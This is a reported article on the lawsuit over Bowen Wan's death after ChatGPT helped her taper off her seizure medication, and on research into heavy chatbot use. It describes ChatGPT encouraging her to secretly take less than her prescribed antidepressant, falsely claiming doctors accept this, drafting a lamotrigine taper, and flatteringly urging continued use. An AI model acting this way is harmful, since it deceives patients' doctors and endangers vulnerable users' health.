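# Layoff, visa pressure and heavy chatbot use behind Bowen Wan's reliance on ChatGPT

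## The death, the lawsuit and the sources

Bowen Wan, a software engineer from China, died at home in Seattle in February 2026, aged 31. She had severe epilepsy, and in the weeks before her death she stopped taking the drug that controlled her seizures, following a schedule drafted by OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. The same day, the New York Times published a report by Teddy Rosenbluth, who had access to the complete record of Wan's conversations with the chatbot. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from that report or the parents' legal complaint. It is harder to explain why a patient under a specialist's care came to rely on a chatbot for such a decision, but her illness, her isolation, the loss of her job and the immigration deadline that came with it are all relevant.

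### Her life and the cause of death

Wan moved to the United States from a small village in China, according to Rosenbluth's report, which ran in The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). By 2019 she was working for Amazon, according to Cara's *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (2026). Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), published by the Swedish business site Realtid, adds that her field was machine learning, that she was an only child and that she learned she had epilepsy at 14.

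Epilepsy is a brain disorder in which bursts of abnormal electrical activity cause repeated seizures. Some seizures are convulsions, while others are lapses of awareness that someone on the phone may notice only as silence. One drug controlled Wan's seizures for more than ten years and then stopped working, according to ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), a Russian translation of Rosenbluth's report. After other drugs failed, she found relief with lamotrigine, a common anti-seizure medicine that reduces the excessive firing of nerve cells. She took 400 milligrams a day, and her seizures fell to a few a month. Doctors normally lower the dose gradually and under supervision, because seizures can return without the drug.

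Wan sent her last message to ChatGPT late on 11 February 2026. She died on or about 12 February, and a family friend found her on the 14th. The King County medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies without warning and an examination finds no other explanation, such as injury, drowning or poisoning. Many of these deaths follow a seizure, but the diagnosis does not require proof of one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, wrote that Wan "died of a seizure", which is more definite than the official finding.

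The finding also doesn't settle whether Wan would have lived had she kept taking the drug, which is the question her parents have put to the court. There is real support for their view. Poorly controlled convulsive seizures are the best-known risk factor for SUDEP, and Colliander reported that the lamotrigine in her blood was at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. But Wan still had seizures every month on the full dose, and some people with epilepsy as severe as hers die of SUDEP while taking their medicine as prescribed. Stopping the drug very probably raised her risk. Expert witnesses will have to address how much it did so, and whether the added risk led to her death, if the case gets that far.

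### What the parents allege

Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu filed their suit in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. Colliander reports that they are suing OpenAI, three related companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Schenk Law Firm represents the parents, along with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which acts for families who blame social media and AI products for harm to their children.

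The most unusual claim is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a license when it designed the taper, the stepwise reduction of Wan's dose to zero. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* presents this as the parents' leading allegation. Colliander lists the claim as negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine, and of psychology, under California law. The reasoning seems to be that California forbids people without a license to diagnose and treat patients, and that ChatGPT interpreted Wan's symptoms, wrote her a dosing schedule and revised it as she reported new symptoms. OpenAI, which supplied ChatGPT, would therefore have broken a rule that exists to protect patients, and such a breach can count as negligence.

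A court would have to accept that software that generates text can practise medicine, or that a company practises medicine by offering it. Colliander notes that OpenAI has already argued in another case that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, so it may well make a similar argument about medicine.

The parents also claim product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death. The product claims treat ChatGPT as a manufactured thing with a faulty design, while another claim treats it as an unlicensed doctor. These fit together a little awkwardly, but plaintiffs often plead alternative theories and need only one to succeed. Much of the design argument concerns GPT-4o, the model (the system that generates ChatGPT's replies) that Wan mostly used. Cara highlights the allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to release without proper safety testing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update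 that had made the model too flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day before Wan's friend found her.

Some of the parents' points are narrower and easier to check. According to Colliander's summary, they argue that OpenAI's own rules for its models treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a fixed limit, but treat the limit on medical advice as a default that a user can override in conversation. Anyone can check this against the published rules. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), 凤凰网's detailed Chinese summary of the Times report, recounts that the parents also suggest Wan's use of Chinese made the chatbot less likely to refuse to give medical advice. Experts could test this by putting the same questions to the model in Chinese and English.

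OpenAI has called the death heartbreaking and said it involved a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The day after the lawsuit was filed, EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested the allegation that the taper contributed to her death.

### The coordinated cases

OpenAI already faced many other suits when this one was filed. When plaintiffs in different California counties bring suits that raise the same questions, the courts can coordinate them, so that one judge manages them all but each plaintiff keeps a separate case. Judge Stephen M. Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026, about nine days before Wan died. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped them under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI had supported coordination, and the plaintiffs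 in two of the suits had opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused most activity in the suits until a coordination trial judge took charge.

Wan's parents filed their lawsuit as an "add-on" to this group of cases. Rulings on shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is legally a product, could therefore shape their case before any jury hears evidence about lamotrigine.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases alleged in a November 2025 memorandum, on file with the Superior Court of California, that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. They pointed to its lasting memory of personal details, human-like manner, flattery of users and constant availability, which they said were capable of "supplanting human relationships". The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms now representing Wan's parents, helped produce the memorandum,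 so some of the parents' lawyers held this theory while Wan was still alive. The theory may still be true of her, but her dependence on ChatGPT needs separate evidence.

The closest parallel among the other suits is probably one filed in May 2026 by the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that the family blames an overdose on ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances. Wan's case differs because the drug was prescribed and doctors were treating her at the time. Tech Justice Law (2026), another legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 October, eleven days before the Wan filing.

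### Timeline

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | With her seizures back, Wan goes on medical leave from Amazon | ИноСМИ |
| 2022 | She seeks a green card (permanent residence) through her employment | Cara |
| February 2023 | The record of her ChatGPT conversations begins | 凤凰网 |
| November 2025 | She learns that Amazon is laying her off | Colliander |
| January 2026 | She asks ChatGPT about lowering her lamotrigine | 凤凰网 |
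| 3 February 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates the earlier suits against OpenAI | Superior Court of California |
| 10 February 2026 | By this date she has stopped lamotrigine completely | Cara |
| 11 February 2026 | She sends her last message | 凤凰网 |
| About 12 February 2026 | She dies | Cara |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Cara |
| 14 February 2026 | A family friend finds her | Cara |
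| 27 October 2026 | Her parents sue, and the Times publishes its report | Colliander |

### How far to trust each source

The complaint is good evidence of whom Wan's parents blame and why. It draws on her own conversations with ChatGPT, but the parents' lawyers chose the passages. In some replies ChatGPT sent her back to her doctors, and the lawyers had little reason to dwell on those.

The chat logs are much stronger evidence. They contain more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 to February 2026, all written before anyone was considering a lawsuit. They can show what Wan asked, when she asked it and what ChatGPT answered. They contain only her own account of what happened outside the chats, such as whether she took exactly the dose she reported. Most readers have also seen only the passages that Rosenbluth or the lawyers selected.

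This limit matters most for her motives. Nobody can interview Wan, so her reasons for wanting less of the drug are known mainly from what she typed. A reason she gave while asking for help with a plan may have been her whole reason, or just the one she expected would get ChatGPT to help.

Her father's interview with the Times is a partial check on the logs. In ИноСМИ's translation, Qun Wan recalls a telephone call in early February in which his daughter said that she had begun splitting tablets to cut her dose by a quarter. When he begged her to listen to her doctors, she retorted that they did not care how the side effects affected her life. His account calls for some caution because he is a plaintiff and is remembering one of their last conversations. But he also told the paper that she had changed her medicines on her own before, which does not help his case and makes the rest of his account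 easier to believe. His knowledge was incomplete. According to the transcripts that Cara cites, she was taking no lamotrigine by 10 February.

Nicholas Poolos, the neurologist who treated her at UW Medicine in Seattle, is an authoritative source on her seizures, her drugs and the advice he would have given. He has a professional interest in how readers judge her care, although the parents have not sued him. He is a weaker source on her use of ChatGPT. He told the Times he had not known that it helped her write to him in 2025 asking for a change of medication.

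The finding of SUDEP is the most neutral fact in the case because the medical examiner has no stake in the suit, but press accounts mostly report it secondhand. Colliander attributes it to the family's law firm, and WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) attributes it to *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), from the Seattle station KIRO 7.

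Wan wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Chinese, with some English. The quotations in circulation are translations, in some cases translations of translations, and small words can change in the process. In 2025 she asked ChatGPT about dividing tablets of a different drug without telling her doctor. In the English that Harrison Dupré quotes, Wan asks whether they could "cut the pills ourselves", which sounds as though she and the chatbot were acting together. The Russian version of the same sentence has only a word for doing it on one's own. A reader could take "ourselves" as a sign of attachment to the chatbot, but the Chinese original may not support that reading.

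Counting the articles about the case also overstates the independent evidence. Cara, Colliander, Harrison Dupré and 凤凰网 all draw on the Times report, the complaint or both, so their agreement adds little. Errors can also enter as outlets repeat the story. WPXI, for instance, reports that Wan took lamotrigine for several years, whereas 凤凰网, which follows the Times more closely, describes a newer drug whose dose her doctors had been raising over roughly the year before the layoff.

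## Illness, isolation and 1,500 messages a week

Wan had stopped taking epilepsy drugs on her own twice before ChatGPT existed. The most detailed account of her medical history is 新周刊's *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on the complaint. She started having brief losses of consciousness at 11. After her diagnosis at 14, she took carbamazepine, an older anti-seizure drug, and had no seizures for about three years. But she felt it dulled her mind, and later told an American doctor that she had struggled to say even two or three words of Wu, the language of her home region. She stopped taking the drug at 17, in the summer before she left for university, and the seizures came back.

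In 2014 she transferred to Arizona State University, where she later doubled her dose. Her American medical records describe no clear change in her seizures, but also all-day exhaustion and new difficulty finding words in Mandarin. The drug was probably not fully working while she was still a student, since she would otherwise have had little reason to double the dose. The usual press account, that it stopped working after many years, is therefore too simple.

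### Medical leave

Her seizures became much harder to live with around 2021, two years after she joined Amazon. Harrison Dupré describes them as almost daily, and 凤凰网 reports that she sometimes had several a day even after trying other drugs. 新周刊's summary of the complaint gives a lower figure, four to ten a month. The figures may describe different periods, because her condition varied a lot and lamotrigine later helped.

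One of the drugs she tried in 2021 made her extremely tired and unsteady, and she had trouble speaking in all three of her languages. She stopped taking it after less than three weeks, without her doctors' approval. She then saw a different doctor at UW Medicine's regional epilepsy center and explained what she had done and why. She said she was afraid of the side effects and didn't want to try again for the time being. Four years later she did something similar with an antidepressant, but hid it.

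Poolos also recommended brain surgery, according to 新周刊, but Wan declined because she feared it would harm her thinking. Surgeons can sometimes remove or disconnect the tissue where seizures begin, and doctors usually consider this once several drugs have failed. It ends or greatly reduces seizures for many suitable patients, but it can damage memory or language if the tissue lies close to the areas that support them. Wan's refusal fits her reasons for abandoning both drugs. She seems to have been willing to put up with many seizures to protect her ability to think and speak, which had got her from a small town in Jiangsu to a job at Amazon.

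She went on disability leave in late 2021. 新周刊 reports that she returned to Amazon as a software engineer in September 2024 and stayed until March 2025, when her seizures forced her to take leave again. Most other accounts give the impression that she never went back to work. Amazon laid her off after this second leave began. Working for half a year with epilepsy and its drugs probably made her later fears about her mind more concrete.

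### Her parents' calls and the chatbot

During her leave, Wan rarely went out except to buy groceries. She believed a seizure outside could kill her, a reasonable fear for someone who might lose awareness in traffic or on a staircase. People with uncontrolled seizures generally can't drive, either. Wan also found it hard to make friends. According to 新周刊, she couldn't bear the thought of having a seizure in front of someone she had just met, and she didn't count on new friends to be understanding.

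Wan's parents were in China and phoned her often, and 凤凰网 describes these calls as an important part of her contact with the outside world. Her parents also had a friend in Seattle whom they could ask to check on her, but there is little sign in the published accounts that she saw anyone nearby regularly.

Wan opened a ChatGPT account in February 2023, more than a year into her leave. She asked about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits, and later about her medicines. Someone on long medical leave in the United States has to deal with an employer, an insurer and often a separate benefits administrator, each with its own forms and deadlines, and Wan had to manage this in her third language while ill. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that AI can help people understand health information, handle insurance and prepare for appointments, and much of Wan's use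 fit that description.

Her use of ChatGPT became more personal over time, and she sometimes talked to it for hours, until late at night. Lack of sleep is a common trigger for seizures, so these sessions may have harmed her health, though the published accounts don't tie any particular seizure to them. In March 2025, the month her return to work ended, she told ChatGPT that she was coming to see it "as a friend", as quoted by Harrison Dupré. The timing may be a coincidence, but going on leave meant losing her colleagues again, while she could still talk to the chatbot.

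Her spending on ChatGPT also rose. 新周刊 reports that she subscribed to Plus, at $20 a month, in December 2024 and moved to Pro, at $200 a month, in April 2025. Pro removes most limits on use, which was probably its main attraction for her, since she wrote hundreds of messages a day. She was paying ten times as much while on disability leave, which suggests that she had become unwilling to limit her use.

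At some point she told GPT-4o that she was chatting with it too much, and it replied that the important thing was to keep enjoying the chats. A friend or a therapist would probably have asked what she meant. The exchange is a small, clear example of the sycophancy critics blamed GPT-4o for, and it supports the parents' argument that the product encouraged her to keep using it. But one exchange can't show whether ChatGPT usually answered such doubts this way.

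Benjamin Schenk, the parents' lawyer, has a broader explanation for the attachment. He told reporters that the model used what people told it to present itself as "a comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide", according to WPXI. This is plausible for Wan, who had a complicated medical history and must have been tired of explaining it, so a chatbot that already had the details would have appealed to her. But having those details would also have made ChatGPT better at helping with her insurance, so the appeal is weak evidence that the design was faulty.

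Meanwhile, her father recalls, she called home less once she became absorbed in ChatGPT. This is the best evidence that the chatbot took the place of people in her life, but it's fairly thin, because her father had to infer why the calls became rarer. Depression also makes people withdraw from their families, and by 2025 her doctors were treating her for it. 新周刊 points out that the complaint includes many of her exchanges with ChatGPT but very little about her time with friends, so nobody can tell from it whether the chatbot displaced relationships she already had. Her phone records might help by showing whether the calls fell off before or after her messages to ChatGPT multiplied. Controlled experiments on chatbots and loneliness bear on the general question, but they can't settle what happened in one family.

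### The antidepressant

In April 2025 Poolos prescribed her citalopram, a common antidepressant. Depression often accompanies epilepsy. According to the complaint, her medical records described moderate to severe symptoms of depression, including thoughts of suicide.

Wan was worried about how the drug would affect her mind. She had been back on leave for only a few weeks and still hoped to return to software development. IT之家's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that in May she asked ChatGPT whether the new antidepressant would affect her ability to write code at Amazon. She also gave it the details of the prescription.

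ChatGPT first advised her against the drug. In 新周刊's account, it told her that as long as she could still clearly ask whether she should take it, she shouldn't take it yet. This was bad advice based on bad reasoning, because most people with depression can ask that question clearly, so the test would keep nearly all of them off treatment. But the reply treated her clarity of mind as the thing to protect, and that was what she cared about most.

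She then had ChatGPT compare drugs and doses and help her write to Poolos to ask for escitalopram in place of citalopram, starting at 2.5 milligrams a day. Citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and escitalopram contains only the one that produces most of the antidepressant effect. Poolos replied that he could prescribe it but that the difference was very small. He saw no point in starting so low and recommended 5 milligrams, half the usual starting dose for adults.

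Wan pasted his answer into ChatGPT. According to IT之家, the chatbot advised her to accept the 5-milligram tablets while knowing privately that she was getting them to take less. Harrison Dupré quotes it as suggesting that she could "start microdosing". Wan then asked whether she could cut the tablets after collecting them and not tell the doctor. ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that", and described a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly allow, especially for patients as "highly cognitively sensitive" as her. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of the term and wouldn't advise a patient to do this. A few days later, Wan cut the tablets into quarters and began taking a quarter of the dose Poolos had recommended.

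The accounts differ on who came up with the plan. In IT之家's condensed version, ChatGPT tells Wan to divide the tablets in secret. In the longer versions from 凤凰网 and 新周刊, Wan raises the idea of cutting the tablets without telling the doctor. 凤凰网 adds that the chatbot had first suggested letting him prescribe as he saw fit and then choosing her own dose. The longer versions are probably closer to the logs, because they keep the order of the questions and answers. They also make responsibility harder to divide. Wan brought up secrecy, but if 凤凰网 has the order right, ChatGPT had already suggested getting round the prescription, and when she asked about hiding it, the chatbot gave her a technical-sounding name for the practice and falsely assured her that doctors accept it.

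Taking a quarter of a low dose of escitalopram was much less physically dangerous than stopping an anti-seizure drug, and was unlikely to hurt her directly. But it was also unlikely to help her depression, and it meant Poolos was working from false information. If she had told him that her mood was no better, he would have been judging a dose she wasn't taking, and might have raised it or changed the drug for no good reason.

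All this happened about six months before Amazon told her she was losing her job. The layoff therefore can't explain why she turned to ChatGPT to get round a prescription, though it may explain why she later did so in such a hurry and with a far more dangerous drug. She was already concerned about work in the spring of 2025, when she still had a job to go back to, and was weighing each medicine by its effect on her coding.

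She had probably long been inclined to limit her own medicines, and by 2025 she could turn to ChatGPT at any hour for help doing it and approval for keeping quiet about it. In 2021 she had been frank with a specialist about giving up a drug, which lends some support to the stronger claim that ChatGPT taught her to deceive her doctors. But that comparison rests on two episodes, and the published accounts don't show whether she was equally frank with everyone who treated her in between. As far as anyone has reported, nothing went visibly wrong and Poolos didn't find out, so she may well have concluded that the method worked.

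### Counting the messages

Outlets disagree on whether the figure of 1,500 messages a week includes ChatGPT's replies. 凤凰网 reports that Wan sent more than 1,500 a week on average in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026), published by the same newsroom on the same morning, reports that she and the chatbot exchanged that many. The second article relies on Harrison Dupré, who wrote of 1,500 messages "with ChatGPT", which could mean either. Wan wrote about 214 messages a day if the figure counts only hers, and about half as many if it counts both sides.

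The size of the full record helps decide between the two. It contains more than 270,000 messages from both sides over about 156 weeks, or roughly 1,730 a week. The figures in the table are rounded and based on one reply per message.

| | If the 1,500 covers both sides | If the 1,500 covers only Wan's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in 2025, both sides | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| Messages left for the other two years | 192,000 | 114,000 |
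| Weekly average in those two years, both sides | 1,850 | 1,100 |

The second reading is much more likely. It means that Wan's use of ChatGPT nearly tripled in 2025. The first would mean that she used it less that year than in the years before, which contradicts the accounts that her use grew.

The count for her busiest month also suggests that Wan herself sent 1,500 messages a week in 2025. 新周刊 reports a peak of 10,761 messages in September 2025, or 358.7 a day, and its wording suggests that this includes ChatGPT's replies. But if Wan sent 1,500 a week, she and ChatGPT together averaged about 13,000 messages a month that year, which is more than the reported peak. The September figure would then have to cover only her messages. If both figures instead include the replies, the months outside 2025 averaged about 8,000 messages, against about 6,500 in 2025, even though she had no paid subscription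 for most of that earlier period. This is possible but hard to believe.

All of this is inference. A chat record can contain several replies to one message if the user asks for another answer, and the Times and the parents' lawyers may have counted differently. Either could settle the question by explaining how they counted.

If the figures cover only her side, she wrote a message every four or five minutes on average in 2025, assuming 16 waking hours a day, and one about every two minutes and forty seconds in September. In practice she would have written in long bursts. Many of the messages may have been very short, as they are in any chat between friends, so the count is a better guide to how often she turned to the chatbot than to how much she wrote.

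Her use peaked about two months before she heard about the layoff, so that news can't have caused the peak. The severity of her epilepsy doesn't explain it well either, because her seizures were becoming rarer over roughly the same year, as lamotrigine took effect. If she had turned to ChatGPT only because she was too ill to see people, her use might have fallen as the seizures did, but it rose. Her second leave from Amazon, her depression and habit fit the timing better.

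### Compared with other users

The best figures on ordinary use come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI's economists wrote it with the Harvard economist David Deming and analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the paper as a benchmark, gives the totals for July 2025 as about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week. That averages just under 26 messages per user per week.

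These appear to be the users' own messages. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's summary of the research, describes people as sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which agrees with the weekly total. If Wan's figures count only her own messages, which is the likelier reading, she sent about 58 times as many as the average user in 2025, and close to 100 times as many in September. Even if the 1,500 included ChatGPT's replies, she would have sent about 29 times the average.

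The average is a low benchmark, though, because the 700 million users include everyone who asked a single question that week. A small share of users probably sent a large share of the messages, and many of them may have used ChatGPT as much as Wan did. The totals also combine the Free, Plus and Pro plans. A comparison with other Pro subscribers, many of whom pay $200 a month because they use ChatGPT all day, would better show how unusual she was.

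The subjects Wan raised were common. More than 70% of messages on these plans had nothing to do with work, and practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly four-fifths of conversations. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to a July 2026 OpenAI figure cited by 新周刊. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a newer study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper, covers 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan between December 2022 and February 2026, almost exactly the period of Wan's record. It argues that how people use a chatbot matters as much as what they ask about, because they can go back and forth with it in a way they can't with a search engine.

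*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about health, fitness, beauty and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, tied with tutoring for the longest of any common topic. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96. At about three turns each, Wan's 214 messages a day would have filled nearly 70 ordinary conversations about health. The Australian figures come from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to the model in exchange for sharing their transcripts. They had less reason than paying subscribers to have long conversations, so the real gap between Wan and ordinary users is probably smaller. Still, a typical user who asks about a medicine leaves after an answer or two, while Wan often stayed for hours and had time to ask the same question again in different words.

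## What studies show about heavy chatbot use

In 2025 Wan wrote about 214 messages a day to ChatGPT while she was ill, depressed and mostly alone. Her heavy use may have made her depend on the chatbot, or her illness and loneliness may have made her use it heavily. A survey can't separate these explanations, because the heaviest users would probably be the loneliest either way. An experiment can, in principle, because researchers assign chatbots at random, so the groups start out alike and any later difference probably comes from the chatbot. Such experiments now give fair support to the idea that a chatbot's manner can make people want more of it. There is much less experimental evidence that talking to one for hours a day makes people lonelier.

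### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the best-known trial in 2025. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and one researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100 each. Participants had to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more engaging voice. It also randomly assigned them to receive daily prompts on personal subjects, such as a treasured memory, to receive daily prompts on practical ones, such as how to budget, or to choose their own topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness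 on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant effect of the assigned chatbot version or subject on any of these outcomes. An earlier summary of the trial, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), had reported less loneliness and dependence among voice users after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the assigned version may have changed how long people used the chatbot, in which case comparing only people with equal usage undoes part of the random assignment.

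The revised result is therefore more reliable, though it doesn't rule out small effects. About 327 people used each version, which is usually enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), but a study of that size can easily miss a smaller one.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever group they were in, ended the month lonelier, had less contact with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues also divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time spent using it. In the heaviest-using groups, contact with people fell significantly, while dependence and problematic use rose.

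The researchers didn't assign these people to use ChatGPT more, so this part of the trial shows only a correlation. It is somewhat better evidence than a single survey, because the scores changed during the month and the heavy users weren't simply people who had arrived lonely and stayed that way. But someone having a bad month, for example after a breakup or a new diagnosis, would have had more reason to talk to ChatGPT and less contact with friends.

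The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely and socialized less, but either change might have happened anyway. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

### Heavy users outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as affection or requests for support, so that no person had to read them. The researchers focused on "power users" of the voice feature, who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day.

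Most of the roughly 6,000 power users in the main analysis showed most of these signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey of 4,076 people, power users were only slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Heavy use alone is a poor guide to attachment. Wan told the chatbot in March 2025 that she was coming to see it as a friend, and users who felt that way had more emotional conversations. Her remark makes it more plausible that she was attached than her message count alone would.

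Over three months, the emotional content of conversations stayed level or fell for most power users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's behavior or events in those users' lives had caused the rise. It is similarly unclear whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in Wan's life, such as the layoff and visa pressure, led to Wan's reliance on it.

### Loneliness and attachment

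The strongest evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a set of randomized trials with 3,534 people. The researchers used steering vectors, patterns of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but their enjoyment declined over four weeks. During the same weeks, they showed growing signs of attachment and became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Dependence can develop in this way, as people come to want something more without liking it more.

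Moderately relationship-seeking models produced more attachment than the most relationship-seeking ones. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health. These findings don't contradict the MIT and OpenAI trial, which varied the medium and the topic, and changed the voice's personality only through written instructions.

GPT-4o's warmth may have affected Wan in a similar way. She told it that she was chatting too much and carried on, which is consistent with wanting the chats more than she liked them. But this is only one remark, and the trials don't show how relationship-seeking the ordinary GPT-4o was compared with the steered models.

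A smaller trial gives less reason to think chatbots are addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the games more habit-forming. The review also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or similar pressure when users tried to say goodbye, which made people stay longer. An audit of companion apps isn't evidence that ChatGPT did the same, but it shows that a company can increase use without making its product more helpful.

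Month-long trials are too short to show what happens to someone like Wan, who used ChatGPT for three years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people accounted for the link. Wan's parents describe the same sequence. The finding is still a correlation, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, so heavy use doesn't always last.

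Loneliness also leads people to use chatbots. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* summarizes research in which students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood, but students who frequently did so did not necessarily become lonelier over time. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers said they couldn't determine whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

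The two explanations can also reinforce each other. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a close study of conversations with AI companions, dependence often appeared after people had confided in a chatbot and received support, and some came to depend on it for advice after repeated support. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person was already lonely, but the chatbot's support could still have made the next conversation more likely.

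### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated exactly a year before Wan's parents sued, estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so 0.15% would be about a million people a week. OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment that came at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare, and that the estimate could change significantly as its methods improved.

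Wan might have met this definition, since her father remembered that she called home less. But the measure could also have missed her. Of the 18 billion messages people were then sending each week, 0.03% is only about five flagged messages for each flagged user. Someone who wrote 1,500 messages a week, mostly about insurance, symptoms and pills, could rely heavily on ChatGPT without often expressing affection for it. Wan relied on it most dangerously for medical advice, and a measure of emotional attachment isn't designed to detect that.

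The company also said that an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, had cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. In difficult conversations of this kind, outside clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Wan mostly used GPT-4o, so she may have gained little from the update. OpenAI was also moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but the published accounts don't show whether it moved any of hers.

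### How closely the participants resemble Wan

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day each. Wan wrote roughly 20 times as many a day in 2025, or closer to 40 times as many if the trial's total includes the chatbot's replies. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. Their results can't be extended to someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours, because the effects may level off at high use or become much worse.

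The power users in Phang and colleagues' analysis probably come closer to Wan's level of use. But that analysis covered only English conversations held through the voice feature, while Wan typed mostly in Chinese. It also had no information about users' health. The Gallup respondents were at least nine years younger than Wan. People have usually used Character.AI for company, whereas Wan opened her ChatGPT account and asked about benefits and insurance.

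None of these groups was made up of people with uncontrolled epilepsy who were afraid to leave home. For such a person, the harm to her social life would be serious if a chatbot took the place of other people, but slight if it filled hours that would otherwise have been empty.

Even a perfect trial would give only an average effect. If a warm chatbot raised a group's average dependence, the whole rise might come from a tenth of the participants, and the average wouldn't show whether Wan was more like them or the people who didn't change. It also wouldn't show how she would have lived without ChatGPT.

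### Handing over decisions

Research on handing decisions to a chatbot is closer to what went wrong in Wan's case than research on loneliness is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for three risks: that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values.

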